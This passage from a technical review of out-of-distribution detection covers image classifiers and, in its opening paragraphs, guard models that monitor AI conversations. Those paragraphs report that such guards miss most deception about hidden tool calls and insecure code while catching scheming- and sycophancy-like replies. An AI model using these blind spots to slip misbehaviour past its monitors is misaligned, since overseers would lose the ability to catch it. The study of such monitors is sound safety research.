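Feng and colleagues' published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they also include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and both monitors caught about 91% of those. The gain comes almost entirely from the first four rows, and recall on the other three stayed close to a random score's. With only Mahalanobis distance added, the guard caught 8.5% of the hidden tool calls and 1.8% of the insecure code. Perplexity works poorly on deception about tools because only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect.

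This benchmark doesn't grade its tests as near or far either. Its closest equivalent to near-OOD is three sets on scheming, sycophancy and control, which pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies. Contrary to the pattern in images, the guard did much better on these than on the tool and code sets, whose prompts are also unusual. In a plot of a larger guard model's activations, the sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the line that separated safe from unsafe training conversations, while the tool and code conversations lay far from it. This suggests that a guard model can detect a new kind of failure if it resembles the unsafe examples in its training data, which would explain the difference in results.

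The Mahalanobis detector also flagged harmless inputs that were unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 10.9% for the guard with perplexity and none for the guard alone. The guard with Mahalanobis missed over 98% of the insecure code, so a change of language affected its score far more than unsafe content did. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left the average recall unchanged, but developers can make this correction only for kinds of harmless input they have already identified.

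## What reduces near-OOD failures, and at what cost

Remedies for near-OOD failures differ mainly in the information they add. The least demanding make better use of the ID features a detector already has, while others add information the classifier never had, such as images of other classes or the names of classes that might appear. Most remedies help, a few by a lot, but error rates remain high.

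### Subtracting what the known classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined why the plain Mahalanobis score does badly when a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 meets images from CIFAR-10. They split the squared distance from a class mean into a sum over the principal directions of the shared covariance matrix Σ:

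$$M_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)=\sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $l_i$ is the distance from the class mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of training features around their class means along that direction. In the 120 directions with the highest variance, OOD images were clearly farther from the class mean than ID images. In the other directions, both groups were about equally far from it, and the sum of these terms masked the difference.

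The correction fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all training features regardless of class. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the squared distance to it, $M_0$:

$$S_{\text{RMDS}}=-\min_c\,\big(M_c(h)-M_0(h)\big)$$

The log density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance, so this score is a likelihood ratio in disguise:

$$\log p_c(h)-\log p_0(h)=\tfrac12\big(M_0(h)-M_c(h)\big)+\text{constant}$$

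It is high when the best-fitting class explains the features much better than the training set as a whole does.

Suppose huskies and poodles have average coat values of 3 and −3 but the same average leg length, 0. Within each breed, both features have a variance of 1. Over all dogs, the variance is 10 for coat and 1 for legs. The table shows a wolf that lies 4 units beyond the husky mean in one of the two features, and includes only that feature's contribution.

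| Feature in which the wolf differs | Distance to husky | Background distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 16 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Legs | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The subtraction cancels random variation in leg length, which is useful if wolves and dogs have similar legs, but it also cancels any real difference between them. Relative Mahalanobis therefore works best when unseen classes differ from the known ones in the same directions that the known ones differ from each other. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues that met this condition exactly, the method raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

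The gains on real data depended on whether the network had been fine-tuned on the ID classes.

| Network and data | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| ViT-B/16 before fine-tuning, same data | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning, same data | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| BERT (a language model) before fine-tuning, unseen kinds of user request | 75.5% | 92.0% |
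| BERT after fine-tuning, same data | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. This would also fit the small gain on the ImageNet ViT-B/16, where relative Mahalanobis scored only a point higher than plain Mahalanobis. On DNA sequences, however, plain Mahalanobis scored 55.9% with a fine-tuned BERT and relative Mahalanobis scored 72.0%, so fine-tuning doesn't always remove these directions. The correction requires one extra mean and covariance matrix, and no retraining.

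### Removing differences in feature length

*Mahalanobis++* corrects a different error in the model of ID features. The Mahalanobis score models each class as a Gaussian, which in many dimensions implies that all features in a class have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,000 directions of variance 1 and a class mean of squared length 1,000, feature lengths are typically 44.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.9.

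Real feature lengths can vary far more than the Gaussian model predicts. In a SwinV2-B transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, they differed strongly both between and within classes. Short feature vectors got high scores whether the image was ID or OOD, so the detector accepted 58.2% of NINCO's images. The same score accepted 31.3% on a less accurate ViT-B/16, whose feature lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

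The remedy is to replace h with $h/\lVert h\rVert$ before estimating the means and covariance. This also makes the shared covariance fit the individual classes better. A measure of how far class variances depart from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2-B, and stayed at 0.05 for the ViT-B/16 because its class variances were already close to the shared one.

With ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, Mahalanobis++ accepted 18.4% of NINCO's images. The success on NINCO doesn't carry over to harder images: on the unseen classes that Rozumnyi and colleagues found inside ImageNet's validation set, a ConvNeXtV2-L accepted 67.8% with the best of 21 detectors. Scaling the feature vectors to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does, adds almost no computation but discards whatever information their length contained.

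### Modelling each class separately

Both corrections still use a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. Suppose coat length has a variance of 0.25 among huskies and 4 among poodles, so the shared variance is about 2.1. If a wolf's coat length differs from the husky mean by 1.5, that difference adds about 1.1 to the squared distance, whereas it would add 9 if the huskies' own variance were used.

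Estimating a full matrix for each class is difficult. For a ResNet-50 it would have about two million distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. Shin and Kim avoid this by measuring 16 directions per class. Their method, PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), has five steps:

1. Scale every feature vector to length 1 and train a sparse autoencoder on the training features. It has 6,144 units, each with its own direction in feature space, and represents each image with at most 32 of them.
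2. For each class, choose the 16 units with the highest average activation on its training images. Their directions span the subspace for that class, and the columns of $Q_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors in it.
3. Compute the mean $m_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the class's training features within the subspace, from at most 300 images.
4. For a new image with predicted class c, compute the squared distance within that subspace.
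5. Standardise this distance and an existing detector's score on correctly classified ID images, then subtract half the distance from the score.

In symbols, with tildes for standardised values,

$$z=(Q_c^\top h-m_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(Q_c^\top h-m_c),\qquad S_{\text{PLUS}}=\tilde S_{\text{base}}-0.5\,\tilde z$$

An image with an average base score but a distance four standard deviations above average gets a combined score of −2, which is low enough for a detector to flag. Each class uses a fixed set of 16 units because the units active on two images of the same class overlap very little, so distances measured over each image's own active units would not be comparable.

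PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. These combinations are far from independent, since they share two near-OOD test sets and each network uses the same distance z for all its detectors. Weak detectors gained much more than strong ones. Energy on the ViT-B/16 rose from 62.4% to 73.3%, but the best available result rose much less. The detector with the best result may differ between columns in the next table.

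| Network | Best AUROC without PLUS | Best AUROC with PLUS | Lowest FPR95 without PLUS | Lowest FPR95 with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 81.5% | 65.6% | 63.2% |
| Swin-T | 79.7% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

By this measure, PLUS removed between 7% and 15% of the remaining ranking errors. These results probably treat OOD images as the positives. If so, even the best combination wrongly flags 61% of in-distribution images when it catches 95% of near-OOD images.

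The gain needs both the chosen directions and the separate covariance matrices, as an ablation with Mahalanobis++ as the base detector confirms.

| Signal added to Mahalanobis++ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| Random directions, separate covariances | 79.6% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Chosen directions, shared covariance | 80.6% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Chosen directions, separate covariances (PLUS) | 81.2% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
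| Each class's main principal components, separate covariances | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.4% |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder is convenient but isn't the source of the improvement, because ordinary principal components did slightly better on both transformers, though the autoencoder's directions were more reliable across all seven networks. To check whether any second detector would have helped as much, Shin and Kim also added z to 714 existing pairs of detectors. Near-OOD AUROC improved every time, so z contains information the pairs lacked.

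Detection got slightly worse on some far-OOD data, by at most about 1.8 points, though 321 of 378 far-OOD comparisons improved. Losses were most common on Textures with the transformers, where half the detectors got worse. Training the autoencoder for the Swin-T took under ten minutes on one graphics card, and scoring adds at most 0.2% to the running time of a typical network.

### Gradients against an artificial outlier

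GROOD, from ElAraby and colleagues, creates an artificial outlier to compare images with. It mixes the early-layer activations of training images with the average activations of their second most likely class, passes the mixtures through the rest of the network, and averages the resulting features into one OOD prototype, q. A simple classifier then uses an image's negative distances to the class means and to q as its logits.

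The gradient in the name is that of the classification loss with respect to q. For any known label it equals

$$\nabla_q L = p_{\text{OOD}}(h)\,\frac{h-q}{\lVert h-q\rVert}$$

where $p_{\text{OOD}}$ is the softmax probability of the imaginary class. The score is minus the distance from this vector to the closest such vector from the training set. No backpropagation is necessary, and the score is another function of the features h, so the limit on what any feature score can detect applies to it too.

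The method can miss a near-OOD image when its gradient is close in length to that of an in-distribution image. For example, if a husky lies 2 units from the husky mean and 10 from q, and other classes are negligible, its gradient has a length of about 0.0003. An outlier 5 units from the mean and 6 from q has a gradient length of 0.27, so it is easy to detect. A wolf 2.5 units from the mean and 9 from q has a gradient length of only 0.0015, close to the husky's.

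GROOD works on transformers, where GradNorm performs very poorly. GROOD's near-OOD AUROC was 76.5% on the ViT-B/16 and 76.1% on the Swin-T, the highest in a comparison with four other detectors, but that comparison left out stronger ones. Shin and Kim measured 80.0% for relative Mahalanobis on the ViT-B/16, and even MSP reached 76.8% on the Swin-T.

Near-OOD performance also depends heavily on how the prototype is built. With ImageNet and a ResNet-50, ElAraby and colleagues got near-OOD AUROCs from 71.3% to 83.5% with different prototypes, and a developer without OOD data can't tell which one to use. The method's default gave 78.9%. Building the prototype from a mixture of OOD sets barely changed this (79%), but building it from 100 images of the OOD set under test raised it by 12 points, to 91.0%.

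### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure changes the features themselves. During training, the network also sees images from outside its classes and learns to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues used the loss

$$L=\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{ID image}}\;+\;0.5\,\underbrace{\Big(-\frac1C\sum_k\log p_k(x')\Big)}_{\text{outlier}}$$

The outlier term in the training loss is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all C classes. Training a dog classifier with foxes and coyotes as outliers therefore favors keeping features that separate them from dogs, and those features may also separate wolves from dogs. Post-hoc scores cannot add such features because they are applied after training.

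On CIFAR-10, Abrahao found that outlier exposure raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.9%, one of the largest gains from any remedy, but it lowered KNN's from 90.6% to 88.9%.

Abrahao also divided the outliers by how closely their features pointed towards a class mean. Training on only the closest group, 13,035 images, gave an AUROC of 94.5%, slightly better than using all 29,850. Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundary around the known classes, and attributes nearly all the gain to the closest group. But the next closest group alone reached 94.0%. Only a much smaller group of more distant outliers helped little, reaching 88.8%, possibly because of its size.

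Outlier exposure lowers accuracy mainly when images of the known classes look different from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from ImageNet, then tested it on the known classes in two other image collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and in corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10 points across these tests, because it had trained the network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the outliers do, which may have made the loss worse on those collections but doesn't explain the loss on corrupted images. Abrahao measured a loss of only one point on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so a developer who checks only standard test accuracy would hardly notice the damage.

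Training with outliers can also look more effective than it is when the training and test outliers are similar. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, Abrahao replaced the ImageNet training outliers with scenery from Places. AUROC fell from 99.9% to 95.2% on TinyImageNet and from 77.4% to 75.1% on CIFAR-10. Abrahao estimates that the near-OOD average was inflated by about 11 points, but this swap lowered it by only 3.5, so the shared ImageNet source explains at most part of the difference between the two test sets.

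Training with artificial outliers requires no extra images. GEODE, Abrahao's method, shuffles each feature's values among the training images in a batch and trains the network to give these mixtures short feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, it raised energy's near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% to 92.3% but lowered KNN's by 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised MSP's AUROC by only 0.2 points compared with ordinary training of the same length, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet it lowered MSP's AUROC by 1.1 points. So far, it has worked well only on data with few classes.

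A more direct way to use outliers is to give them their own class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch the near-OOD inputs, hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Naming classes outside the list

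A vision-language model such as CLIP can compare an image with any name, which makes it possible to describe unseen classes without collecting pictures of them. The NegLabel score adds "negative" names for things outside the known classes. It measures the known names' share of the image's total similarity:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c)+\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)},\qquad a(x,t)=e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

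Here $t_c$ stands for the known names, $\hat t_m$ for the negative names, and cos for the cosine similarity of the image and text vectors. Suppose a wolf image has a similarity of 0.27 to "husky" and a much lower similarity to the other breeds.

| Negative name | Similarity to the wolf image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1.00 |
| circuit board | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| coyote | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| wolf | 0.30 | 0.05 |

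A negative name helps even if it is only closely related to the correct name, but a distant one makes no difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 images from ImageNet's validation set, using eight vision-language models and several lists of negative names. In the table, FPR95 is again the share of OOD images accepted.

| Negative names | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven logit scores for each model) | 77.8% |
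| 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen to be unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier categories proposed by a language model (the EOE method) | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The WordNet words and the close relatives together | 58.8% |
| The 522 true names of the OOD classes | 13.8% |

The researchers produced the close relatives by asking a language model for 20 similar things for each of the 1,000 classes and removing any that were ImageNet classes. Using these relatives raised the detection rate from 22.2% to 41.4%. It also beat WordNet and EOE on every model, even though the researchers had chosen the WordNet list size and EOE prompt wording based on results on these same images. The best single result was 51.2%, compared with 64.4% for the best ordinary classifier and detector.

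Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and the missing names are the obstacle. The result shows that the features separate most of these images from the known classes, but the list of true names is short and contains almost nothing irrelevant. A dictionary that covered every possible object would add many other names that might match ID images, and the experiment doesn't show how well such a list would work.

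The test set also suits the method unusually well, because the annotators kept an image only if they could name what it showed. Many real inputs are hard to name, such as a new eye disease or a damaged part on a production line. The method adds little computation at run time because a developer generates the list once and stores its text vectors. The strongest vision-language model classified 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet, compared with 91.5% for the best ordinary classifier in the study.

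### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's output indicates which known class best fits an input, not whether the input belongs to an unknown class, and that hybrid scores, ensembles, extra classes, outlier exposure and larger models cannot change this. Their experiments are good evidence that these measures don't solve near-OOD detection, but weaker evidence that the measures don't help.

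A hybrid that added standardised MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. PLUS, which also sums scores, improved near-OOD AUROC in every combination tested, so the first hybrid's results don't show that all such sums fail. Still, a sum of scores computed from the same features can't recover a difference those features lack.

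Ensemble methods train several networks and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The argument against them is the same as the one against Bayesian methods, and it is mostly theoretical. The supporting experiment used a single network, and real training sets are finite, so disagreement may still be useful in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to indicate new classes.

Scale greatly reduces near-OOD failures, but many remain. Li and colleagues found that MaxLogit accepted 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Across the 54 models they surveyed, MSP's AUROC jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, probably because the ImageNet-OOD images come from that dataset and the networks had already been exposed to the "unseen" classes.

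A generative model estimates how probable an image is under the ID distribution, but even a perfect estimate can miss OOD inputs because it contains no information about the direction in which they lie. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks values by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 gives 92%, because it ranks lower values as more in-distribution.

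Negative names supply that missing direction, but Li and colleagues did not test them. A model that compares "husky" with "wolf" does more than find the best-fitting known class. The fall from 77.8% to 13.8% when the true names are available fits their diagnosis, since the gain comes from knowledge about the alternatives rather than a better formula for the known classes. It also means that their pessimism applies only to detectors without such knowledge. For unnamed classes, a list of close relatives can help only if one of them resembles the new class more than the known classes do.
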